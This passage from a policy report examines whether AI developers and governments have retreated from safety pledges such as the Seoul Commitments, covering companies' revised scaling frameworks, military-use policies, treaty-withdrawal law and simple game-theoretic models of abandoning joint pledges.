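| Anthropic | 80% | Published; substantially in place, by its own account | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published; implementation in progress | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Published; implementation in progress | C |
| Meta | 67% | Published; substantially in place | C- |
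| xAI | Did not sign | Published; implementation in progress | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) | Did not sign | None | D- |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None | F |

The White House scores are those of Wang and colleagues; the other two columns come from the Future of Life Institute.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. Stopping was the default, but the promise was never quite absolute. A 2024 version already included a narrow exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed the same capability threshold without them.

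Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, reversed this. Under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The Future of Life Institute describes the change as a move from a commitment to pause unilaterally to a "consideration" of pausing that depends on competitors. In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so the policy would seldom require Anthropic to pause when competition was fiercest, which is also when a company is most tempted to skimp on safety.

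Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody while its rivals went ahead. In exchange for what it gave up, it built its new policy around regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety work. The policy also provides for outside reviews of those reports and outside checks on whether the company follows its own procedures. The index's reviewers still judged this framework the most detailed of any company's, with clearer definitions, thresholds and threat models than the rest.

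The same panel also criticized Anthropic most harshly. One reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse it. These judgments are compatible because Anthropic has become more open about its risks while promising less about what it will do if they are too high. Outsiders can learn from a risk report how dangerous a model is, and an outside reviewer can judge whether the report is honest, but neither the report nor the review stops the company from continuing.

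Anthropic's conduct since then counts somewhat in its favour. In 2026 it judged Claude Mythos too consequential to release without tight restrictions, and in June it offered the public a successor with more safeguards. So the company could still hold back a product without the old pledge. But in this case it restricted deployment, whereas the old pledge had also covered training.

Anthropic narrowed its promise, and the new version falls short of the Seoul text. Paragraph IV of that text calls for a process under which a company continues only if the remaining risk stays below its thresholds, whether or not it has a lead. Anthropic therefore abandoned its Seoul commitment by rewriting its promise, but this does not show that it has trained or released a model that the commitment forbade.

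### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI made a similar but more limited change ten months earlier. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, sorted risks into four levels. The company could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. The revised framework of April 2025 added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards.

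The clause requires OpenAI first to confirm that the rival's release has changed the situation. OpenAI must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions strengthen OpenAI's defence. It can say that it will never be the least careful developer, and that safeguards on one model do little good if a similar model is available without them.

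Critics reply that every developer can reason this way. The index's reviewers complained that "all the developers" have a rule that doesn't require strict application when competitors aren't strict either. If each company promises only to be somewhat safer than the least safe one, a single careless release lowers the standard for everyone, and each later adjustment can justify another. OpenAI's condition that it must stay above the rival's level of safety slows this process but doesn't stop it.

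The clause also changes what OpenAI measures. The Seoul thresholds mark levels of risk that are intolerable in themselves, while the clause concerns how much a model adds to existing risks. A model could far exceed a Seoul threshold and still add little risk, because a rival's model had already created it. OpenAI could fit the clause into the Seoul text by calling rivals' models a "relevant risk factor", but the thresholds would then rise whenever the world became more dangerous. The better reading is that OpenAI has narrowed its promise, and would break the Seoul text only if it used the clause to build or release a model that its thresholds would otherwise have stopped.

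Two other OpenAI practices bear on the same promise. The company's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks, so people who also have commercial goals make the final decision. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of a model was finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The Seoul text requires an assessment of risks before deployment. A model that can act on its own may do harm even inside the company, though OpenAI could say that deployment means public release.

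### Google DeepMind and Meta

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model approached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, it would pause further development or deployment, or take extra steps to keep the model from reaching that capability without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, later versions have in effect voided this promise.

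Version 3.0 of Google's framework contains a weaker commitment. If a model poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google will "aim to share" relevant information with appropriate government authorities. This is useful, but it does not replace holding the model back. The framework also now covers more kinds of danger, including manipulation, misaligned models and use inside the company. But it has become less clear what Google will do when it finds a risk, because outsiders cannot tell which body inside the company could halt a release against its executives' wishes.

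Meta said in its February 2025 framework that it would stop developing a model if the risk reached a "critical" level and could not be reduced. It has since replaced that document with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and the index's reviewers found that Meta too had retreated from its commitment to pause. They also criticised Meta for covering a narrower range of risks, not disclosing its thresholds and giving the board no power over deployment decisions.

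Meta's undisclosed thresholds may be the more serious problem under the Seoul text. Companies promised to set out their thresholds, explain how they chose them and give examples of intolerable risks. Meta could rely on paragraph VII, which lets a company withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details. But without knowing the thresholds, people outside Meta can't tell whether a model has crossed them.

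Meta's new framework also commits the company to publish how it intends each frontier model to behave, and then to report how well the model does. It covers loss of control, which Meta had previously done little about. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index. Both Google and Meta narrowed their promises on when to stop while improving other parts of their policies. For both, the evidence of retreat comes mainly from the index's reviewers, and it shows that written policies changed, not that either company released a model its policy had forbidden.

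### Late model reports

Some of the loudest complaints about broken commitments concerned missing documentation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, until about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul Commitments. Google, which had described the first release as experimental, replied that it was honouring them.

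The Seoul text only partly supports the complaint. It sets no deadline for the public reports that signatories promised on their models, but it also makes no exception for experimental releases. Google's delay did not clearly break the wording of the promise, but it defeated much of its purpose, because a report helps users little if it appears weeks after they start using the model.

OpenAI had a better answer in a similar case, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025. It said the model was not at the frontier. The Seoul Commitments cover only frontier models, so if OpenAI was right, they didn't require a report. The weakness is that OpenAI itself decides which of its models count as frontier models.

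Poor reporting began before 2025. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest overall score, yet it failed their indicators on reporting its flagship model's limitations and suitable uses. These lapses don't amount to abandonment, because in both disputes the company was still publishing reports on other models and still accepted that it should.

### xAI and the companies without a framework

xAI had a weaker promise to retreat from. It met the Paris deadline with only a draft, and published its final framework in August 2025. The index's reviewers credited the framework with some useful thresholds. But they found no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment, and nobody with defined authority to make that decision. The thresholds are therefore "effectively non-binding".

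Unlike Anthropic, which weakened an existing rule for stopping, xAI published a document in which such a rule never had much force. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments requires explicit processes for a model that meets or exceeds the thresholds, so xAI has not fully kept its promise. It could answer that implementation is still in progress, which was reasonable in 2025 but becomes less convincing every year. In 2026, xAI also did not respond to the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began, so outsiders have less information than before.

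Mistral and Z.ai both signed at Seoul, but neither had published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. These are the clearest breaches of the Seoul text by any company in the index, although neither is among the index's leaders. In this report's terms, both cases are non-compliance while still professing the promise.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models such as its own. Anyone can download these models, so businesses using them can add the safety controls they need, and independent experts can examine the models. This is a reasonable objection to some of the grades, but it does not explain the missing framework. The Seoul text does not exempt open models, and developers cannot recall them after release.

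Z.ai has not produced the document that the Seoul Commitments require. It generally defers to Chinese government guidance on extreme risks, an approach the index's reviewers called "complete passivity". Yet its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Such a ban is stricter than anything in the Seoul Commitments, and no leader of any other company in the index signed the statement.

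### A joint pause in place of a promise to stop alone

The companies that weakened their own promises to stop have also begun to express support for a joint pause. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would also support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None of the offers defines what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

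The new offers of a joint pause do not replace the promise made at Seoul, where each company agreed to stop at its own thresholds even if the other fifteen carried on. The offers require nothing of anyone until everyone agrees. A joint pause is still a sensible goal, and would probably do more good than a pause by one company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who served on the index's panel, made a stronger criticism in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute. He said that companies that once committed to releasing systems only with suitable safety measures now plan to release them even if this is demonstrably unsafe. The rewritten policies permit something close to that in some circumstances, but they do not show that any company plans to do it.

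### Military use and Google's weapons pledge

From 2018, Google's AI principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. In its new principles, the company promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not rule out any kind of product.

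Google's executives defended the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security. But almost every armed force already claims to respect international law, so the new principle excludes much less than the old list did. Some Google staff have objected to its military work. One DeepMind engineer has told a British employment tribunal that the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

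The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved between 2024 and 2026 from banning military uses to seeking defence partnerships. These changes did not break the Seoul Commitments, which do not cover weapons or military customers. Dropping Google's pledge was a serious reversal, but the pledge was not a shared commitment, because Google made it to the public and its own staff rather than jointly with other developers or to a government.

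### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic worked with the American military but limited how it could use the company's models. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use. Anthropic refused because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. Anthropic kept these limits, which were its own terms of sale and not part of the Seoul Commitments.

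Anthropic's red lines may be narrower than they sound. After reports linked its model to an American strike that killed many children at a school in Minab, Iran, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. The index's reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements" but recognised that it had held to its limits.

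The timing suggests a possible link between this dispute and the new Responsible Scaling Policy, but does not prove one. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until the end of the week to accept the Pentagon's terms. A company under such pressure might well have wanted to look less rigid.

Anthropic's new policy and its refusal of the Pentagon's demand were probably separate decisions, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the Pentagon caused the policy change. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift its limits on military use of existing models, whereas the new policy changed the conditions under which Anthropic would stop developing new ones. Anthropic justified the policy by pointing to competitors, and it refused the Pentagon's demand in the same week. A rewrite of this size also takes longer to prepare than the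 few days of the ultimatum, though the wider argument over military use had begun earlier.

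## How does a party get out, and what does the law allow?

International law has detailed rules on how a state may leave a treaty but hardly any on how it may leave a political declaration. Most of the treaty rules therefore do not apply to eight of the nine AI promises made in 2023 and 2024. The rules still matter because they show what protections the other parties to a declaration lack.

### Leaving a treaty

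Most of the rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which came into force in January 1980. The United States signed it but never ratified it. American officials still accept much of it as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined a convention.

Article 54 gives a state two ordinary ways to leave a treaty, either as the treaty itself allows or at any time if all the other parties consent. Where a treaty has a withdrawal clause, the state usually sends written notice to the depositary (the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records) and remains a party until the notice period ends. The Council of Europe's AI convention works this way. The notice goes to the organisation's secretary general, and the party need not give a reason.

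Some treaties do not mention withdrawal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the UN Charter as an example of an agreement without terms for ending it. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, no party may leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that relies on either exception must give twelve months' notice. A missing exit clause therefore makes a treaty harder to leave, but it does not make a political declaration any harder to leave.

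Article 60 of the Vienna Convention covers the response to another party's material breach, which it defines as repudiating the treaty without a legal ground or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. A report that arrives a few weeks late would not normally qualify. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may end or suspend the treaty. In a larger one, the other parties can do so if they all agree. A state acting alone can only suspend. It can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator if the breach specially affects it, or suspend its own obligations altogether if the breach radically changes every party's position. A treaty that capped the size of AI training runs would probably meet that last condition, since one state's cheating would leave all the others limiting their own training without the safety they had expected in return.

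A state may also claim that circumstances have fundamentally changed, but Article 62 sets strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state also cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. In 1997, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, rejected such a claim by Hungary, which had tried to leave a treaty on building dams by citing political upheaval and new environmental knowledge, among other things.

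It is hard to predict which events would satisfy Article 62 for a treaty limiting AI, but Finke thinks one likely case is a state outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking those inside. That would be a large change, but it is hard to call it unforeseen, because negotiators would worry about outsiders from the start. A state that wanted the right to leave in that case would do better to write it into the treaty.

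Even a state with a good argument under Article 60 or 62 must follow Article 65 before it stops complying. It must tell the other parties what it intends to do and why, and then normally wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, the two must look for a peaceful settlement.

States that have signed a treaty but not ratified it have a much lighter duty. Article 18 requires them not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until they make clear that they do not intend to become parties. The United States took on this duty when it signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024. It could end the duty with a short letter, as it did in 2002 with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The duty is also hard to breach. A signatory that did nothing to carry out a broad convention on AI and human rights would probably not defeat its purpose.

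### Supreme-interests clauses

Arms control treaties often attach a condition to withdrawal. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave if the party itself "decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of the events, and is no longer bound by the treaty once that period ends.

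The word "decides" lets the withdrawing state judge for itself whether something extraordinary happened, whether it was related to the treaty, and how serious the danger was. Other parties may think its reasons absurd, but the clause doesn't let anyone overrule its decision. A court could hear the dispute only if the states involved had accepted its jurisdiction, and even then it would probably hesitate to tell a government what its supreme interests were. The Security Council can act against a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members can veto such action.

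States can still refuse politically to accept a withdrawal. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. This refusal has not brought North Korea back into compliance.

The clause has some value because it makes a government put its reasons in writing, where others can examine them, and leaves some months for bargaining. In an AI treaty, though, the condition might be very easy to meet. New models appear every few months, and a government could cite almost any major release by a rival as an extraordinary event.

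### When a public statement binds a state

A promise can have legal force without being a treaty. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974). Australia sued in May 1973 to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and never appeared before it.

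Between June and October 1974, while Australia's case was pending, the French president and his ministers indicated in a series of public statements that France would move its tests underground and that the summer's atmospheric tests would be its last. An early diplomatic note had added the words "in the normal course of events". In October, the defence minister confirmed to a questioner that he had left this phrase out. The court held, by nine votes to six, that Australia's claim no longer had any object because France had placed itself under a legal obligation to stop atmospheric testing.

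A state binds itself by making a public statement that it intends to be binding. No other state has to accept the promise or offer anything in return. The statement can take any form, including remarks at a press conference. But a court should interpret it narrowly when it limits what the state may do.

Neither government had described the French statements as legally binding. France maintained that its tests had broken no rule of international law, and Australia's attorney-general told the Senate that the French foreign minister's speech "falls far short of an undertaking". The International Court of Justice still inferred that France intended to be bound, based on the content of the statements, the office of the people who made them and the circumstances. It also reasoned that France must have expected other states to rely on them. On this approach, a government could bind itself by a promise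 about AI without describing the promise as legally binding.

Later practice makes this less likely. In *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafts and clarifies international rules, reduced the case law to ten guiding principles. Under these principles, a declaration creates obligations only if it is clear and specific and shows a will to be bound. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can make one by virtue of office, and other officials may be authorised to do so within their own field. Anyone interpreting the declaration must also consider how other states reacted to it.

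The International Law Commission's examples show how often these conditions fail. In two judgments of 1986, the court found nothing in the declarations before it that implied a legal undertaking. In April 1995 the permanent members of the Security Council made statements as nuclear powers to the Conference on Disarmament. States without nuclear weapons doubted that these statements were binding, and the commission thought their content confirmed those doubts. This is an unpromising precedent for AI declarations, which are also general assurances from powerful states about dangerous technology.

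There is a reasonable case for this caution. A report prepared for the International Law Commission records a concern that states should not feel constrained by the possibility of having to accept legal commitments. If any speech might create a legal obligation, ministers would have lawyers hedge their statements, and other states would learn less about what the government intended.

A state may not arbitrarily revoke a declaration that binds it, but it can withdraw one if it has a good enough reason. The tenth principle lists three things to consider: any terms in the declaration about revoking it, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

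### The test applied to the American declaration on military AI

The US-led Political Declaration is a good text to test because the United States launched it and then let it go dormant. It easily passes part of the test, since the United States published it and addressed it to other states, and some of its terms are fairly specific, such as the promise to release information. A lawyer for one of those states could also argue that the Declaration's lack of legal language doesn't settle the question, because France didn't use legal language in 1974 either.

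The declaration probably doesn't show an intention to be legally bound. Its title calls it political, and governments know how to write a binding agreement when they want one. The ten measures use "should", which makes them recommendations rather than commitments. The promise to apply them does use "will", but the rule of restrictive interpretation resolves the remaining doubt in favour of the state that made the promise.

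The commitments also differ in subject. France said it would end a single activity, so one more explosion in the atmosphere would have broken its word. It is much harder to tell when a state has stopped ensuring proper human judgement or adequate testing. The court was also considering statements about the tests that had led to the case, whereas no such dispute was pending when the United States published its declaration.

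If a court nevertheless found the declaration binding, the United States would need a better reason than a change of president to revoke it. But other states could strengthen their case only by showing that they had relied on the American promise, perhaps by limiting a weapons programme they would otherwise have expanded. Few governments would want to produce such evidence. They would also need a court with jurisdiction, and the state being sued can often prevent that. In January 1974, while Australia's case against France was pending, France renounced the treaty that Australia had cited as a basis for the court's jurisdiction.

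The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons comes closer to binding the two states, because their presidents made it and it concerns one identifiable decision. But it affirms that humans should keep control of that decision, which is more a shared view than a promise, so it probably isn't binding either. The Seoul Commitments are even further from being binding. Companies made them, and under the commission's principles only states can bind themselves by declaration.

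### Who can take the United States out of a treaty?

Other states can generally rely on a head of state's notice of withdrawal if it follows the treaty's terms, but American courts have never settled whether the president may send one without Congress. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty but does not mention leaving one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), presidents and Congress usually shared the decision to withdraw in the nineteenth century, and over the twentieth it became normal for presidents to act alone.

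The best-known case is *Goldwater v. Carter*. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, and a group of senators and representatives sued him. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without hearing oral argument. Four justices thought it raised a political question that courts should not decide. Justice Powell thought it premature, because Congress as a whole had not confronted the president. Only Justice Brennan decided that Carter had the power to end the treaty, and he based this on the president's authority to recognise foreign governments, which most treaties do not involve.

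The decision therefore did not establish a general power to leave treaties, but presidents acting alone have since withdrawn from dozens of them. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes a 2018 Justice Department memorandum that treats this history as removing any "serious doubt" that presidents have this power, at least when they follow a treaty's terms.

*Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, rejects that conclusion. It proposes a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement requires as much participation by Congress as joining it did. A president acting alone could then leave an agreement that a president had made alone, but not a treaty that the Senate had approved. The principle is logically appealing, since it seems odd that one person can undo what two-thirds of the senators voting had to approve. But adopting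 it would require the courts to overturn about a century of practice. The Congressional Research Service reports that most scholars take a middle position, that the president may withdraw if international law permits it and Congress has not forbidden it.

Congress has once barred the president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally, in a 2023 law that requires the Senate's consent or an act of Congress to leave NATO. In 2020, President Trump gave notice of leaving the Open Skies treaty, on surveillance flights, without first giving Congress the 120 days' warning that a statute required. The Justice Department then claimed that the power to withdraw belongs only to the president and that Congress may not restrict it. A court might now be more willing to decide such a conflict than in 1979, because there is a statute to interpret. But someone would first have to prove that the withdrawal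 harmed them personally, and members of Congress have often failed to do so.

The Senate's approval of a future AI treaty would therefore give other states little assurance that the United States would stay. Congress would have to restrict withdrawal by statute, and even that might not prevent it.

A president has even more freedom to leave the existing AI declarations. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* classifies such promises as "political commitments", which are not binding under domestic or international law. A president can make them, or drop a predecessor's, without the Senate. The Yale essay argues that Congress should take part in leaving some political agreements, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, where presidents used commercial powers that Congress had delegated to them. A declaration on military use of AI does not obviously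 depend on such powers.

American law requires the government to report certain important non-binding instruments to Congress, as well as binding ones, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Reporting can put a promise on record, but it does not oblige a president to keep it.

### Executive orders and company policies

An executive order rests on the president's own authority over the executive branch, so that president or a successor can revoke it in a day with only a signature. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order within hours of taking office. Regulations that agencies have adopted under an order usually last longer because agencies must follow a set procedure to repeal them. Statutes last longer still, which is why Congress's policy on AI in nuclear command survived the memorandum of June 2026.

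A company's safety policy is about as easy to change as an executive order. Executives usually propose the new text, the board or senior management approves it, and the company publishes it. Neither the other signatories of the Seoul Commitments nor the two governments that received them have a vote. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed any changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also promised to publish each new version, with a log of the differences, before it took effect. These steps give outsiders some warning, but a company can also change the procedure for amending its policy.

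Companies have a more defined exit procedure than states do. Under the Seoul text, they must publicly explain a change of approach. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also requires large frontier developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days. No comparable rule applies to a government that stops carrying out the Political Declaration or the Bletchley Declaration.

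### Leaving without a procedure

Non-binding promises between states need no exit procedure, so they can lapse without notice, a stated reason or a date. The American declaration on military AI fits this description almost exactly. Other cases fit it only in part, because a state's vote at the UN or failure to sign a summit statement can be dated, and governments sometimes explain their decisions.

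States can also stop taking part in a treaty without formally leaving it, so a commitment's legal form may matter less than it seems. Lawfare reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration announced its withdrawal from more than 60 international agreements and organisations, including the UN climate convention. The president's memorandum described withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to" the UN bodies concerned, but Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* points out that leaving the convention requires formal notice and a year's wait. It adds that the United States had already behaved much like a non-party in 2025, when it missed important meetings and failed to submit a mandatory report on its emissions.

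Even so, the other parties to the climate convention could identify the missing report as a breach, and they knew that the United States would remain a party until a year after it gave notice. States that endorsed the declaration on military AI have no such obligation or exit date to refer to. They had no notice period in which to offer the United States different terms or find another government to run the meetings. The United States gave no reason or date for leaving, so they can't tell whether changing the text would bring it back, or when to stop counting on American restraint in planning their own forces. A cautious government may assume that this restraint has ended and loosen its own rules, even if the American armed forces are still applying all ten measures.

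The lack of a procedure helps the other states in one way, because a state can return without formalities, just as it left. A later American president could call the next meeting of the endorsing states without a Senate vote or a new signature. In the meantime, the United States remains on the list of endorsers and so keeps some of the credit for a process it no longer supports.

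## Why would the party in front leave?

Fear of falling behind explains the developers' retreat fairly well, but it is a poor explanation for the American government's. The texts the United States dropped restrained it so little that keeping them would have put it at almost no disadvantage in a race. The change of government explains more of the American record, because the new government disliked the whole enterprise and could easily do without it.

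### The motives on offer

At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). They wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves while adversaries went ahead. Russia and China, he said, were "moving very fast". Yet the Netherlands signed, and Brekelmans argued that the speed of others made work on responsible use more urgent. Every state at the summit could have had the same fear of falling behind, so it cannot by itself explain why some signed and others refused. The text also had no legal force, so signing it did not legally bind anyone. The fear makes more sense if a government expects today's principles to become binding limits later. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that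 some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies.

A leader might also leave because it believes that others already cheat, though there is little sign of this motive so far. In its objections at the UN, the United States did not accuse any other endorser of breaking its word. Anthropic complained that rivals were going ahead, but those rivals had never promised to stop at Anthropic's thresholds. Suspicion of cheating may still matter in private, since outsiders can verify so little.

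The change of government in Washington closely matches the dates when American policy changed, but it explains the timing much better than the reasons. China declined the REAIM texts in 2024 and 2026 under the same leadership, and Anthropic and OpenAI weakened their policies under the same chief executives.

Leaders do not seem to have left because they had come to think AI less dangerous. If they had, we would expect them to return when they became worried again, but the United States still opposed global governance of AI in September 2026, after its policy had become more cautious in the middle of that year. Anthropic is a clearer counterexample. It dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, but by November it had decided that its next model needed stricter safeguards than it could yet provide, which a company that had stopped worrying would not have done.

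Hostility to international authority is a plausible explanation for the American votes against the UN resolution on military AI and against the scientific panel, since American delegates gave it as their reason. It is a poor explanation for American conduct toward the Political Declaration, because the United States wrote the text and ran the meetings, and the text gave nobody any power over American forces.

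The leader can also do without the agreement. American agencies can test the most capable models themselves, while a smaller state depends more on shared norms and on what others disclose. The leader therefore loses little by leaving, but a government still needs some reason to want to leave. In the American case, that reason was probably a dislike of international bodies.

### When states leave international organisations

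Political scientists have better data on a related kind of exit, countries withdrawing from international organisations. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) use a dataset of 534 organisations and 198 countries to count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. In a summary on Good Authority, a political science website, they report that withdrawals took place in 2 percent of country-years (one country in one year).

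A government is more likely to withdraw when its preferences have moved away from those of the other members, and when its power is declining relative to theirs. Both links are statistically significant, though significance does not measure how large they are. The researchers explain them through bargaining. A state that wants different rules but cannot get them by argument or votes threatens to leave. A declining state has reason to do this soon, while its membership is still worth a lot to the others, whereas a rising state can wait.

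Several figures support the bargaining account. Two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change, according to Good Authority, and about half of the states that left came back. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which sets rules for international mail. He won lower costs and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended.

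Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism. States are also no more likely to leave organisations with more authority or tougher enforcement. These findings count against hostility to international authority as a general explanation, although the researchers accept that it can matter in a single case. Membership can also depend heavily on who governs. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, under Reagan, returned under George W. Bush, left under Trump, returned under Biden, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

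On military AI, the United States fits the finding about preferences, as its reversed votes at the UN show, but it fits the bargaining account poorly. Under that account, a leader that expects others to catch up should bargain now, while its signature is most valuable. The United States instead let its own declaration lapse without announcing any demand, and the leading power in AI is not clearly in decline.

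The dataset also covers only formal organisations, which have a founding treaty, at least three members and a secretariat. It leaves out informal groups such as the G7 and treaties without a permanent headquarters, so none of the nine AI promises would appear in it. States that leave formal organisations damage their reputations, partly because everyone can see them leave. A state that quietly stops holding meetings probably does less damage to its reputation.

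### An illustrative game with two developers

A small game shows when fear of a rival is a good reason to leave. The numbers are invented, and only the reasoning matters.

Two equal developers have pledged to limit how they build AI, and they compete for a prize worth 100. If both keep the pledge, or both leave it, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one leaves, it has a 70 percent chance and the other has 30 percent. There may also be a disaster, in which each would lose an amount D, whoever wins. The chance of disaster is 5 percent if both keep the pledge, 15 percent if one leaves and 20 percent if both leave. Each developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of disaster times D.

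| What they do | Expected payoff | Payoff if D = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 50 − 0.05D each | 35 each |
| One leaves | Leaver: 70 − 0.15D; keeper: 30 − 0.15D | Leaver: 25; keeper: −15 |
| Both leave | 50 − 0.20D each | −10 each |

If the rival keeps the pledge, leaving adds 20 to a developer's expected prize and 0.10D to its expected loss, so the developer gains by leaving if D is below 200. If the rival has already left, leaving still adds 20 to the expected prize but adds only 0.05D to the expected loss, because much of the danger is already there. The developer then gains by leaving if D is below 400.

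Below 200, therefore, each developer does better by leaving, whatever the other does. Both leave, although they would have been better off if both had stayed. This is the prisoner's dilemma Brekelmans had in mind. Above 400, each does better by keeping the pledge, even if the other leaves.

When D is between 200 and 400, each developer prefers to keep the pledge if the other does and to leave if the other leaves, which makes this an assurance game. A developer should keep the pledge if it thinks its rival will keep it with probability above 400/D − 1. It needs to be more than 60 percent confident when D is 250, but only a little over 33 percent when D is 300. A leader in this range that loses confidence in its rival can abandon a promise it would rather have kept.

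A leader's incentive to leave depends on whether it would stay ahead under the pledge. If it would, and leaving would raise its chance of winning by only 10 percentage points instead of 20, both thresholds halve, to 100 and 200. The leader has more reason to leave if the pledge would let the others catch up.

The game leaves out a good deal. It has only two developers, who agree on the odds, and no government intervenes. They choose once, so neither can punish the other later or win back its trust. The most serious omission is the harm to everyone else. D counts only the developer's own losses, and a company cannot lose more than everything it has, however much it harms other people. A disaster could therefore be terrible for the world and still leave D below 200.

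### A published model of the race

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on chips with built-in guarantees about their use, model two major powers that have agreed to limit AI. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race at 0, the same as a catastrophe. Let W be the value of winning, p the probability that an open race ends in catastrophe, and q the probability that the first side to break the agreement goes on to win. Neither side gains by breaking it as long as

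W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

With W at 1.5 and p at 0.1, values the paper treats as reasonable, the agreement holds if q is below 0.74. With W at 2, the limit falls to about 0.56, so the result depends heavily on how much governments value supremacy, which nobody can measure. The paper gives 1/W as the level of p above which breaking the agreement is never advantageous, whatever the value of q, but the inequality implies 1 − 1/W, which is one third when W is 1.5.

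In their model, the other side always abandons the agreement once it detects a violation, so there is no counterpart to the range above 400, where a developer keeps its pledge even if its rival has left. The speed of detection matters more. q stays near 0.5 if the other side notices quickly, but the first to break can build a long lead if violations stay hidden. Most of the AI promises of 2023 and 2024 have no means of detecting violations, so they do badly by this measure.

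Aarne and Petrie treat a leader's decision to join as the same problem with a higher q. They suggest that a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join. With their example values it would not, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, which is above 1. It would join only if p were above about 17 percent, or if the trailing state offered concessions that made the agreement worth more to the leader. They also concede that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than to a catastrophe. That preference could make breaking the agreement somewhat more tempting.

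### The case against stopping alone

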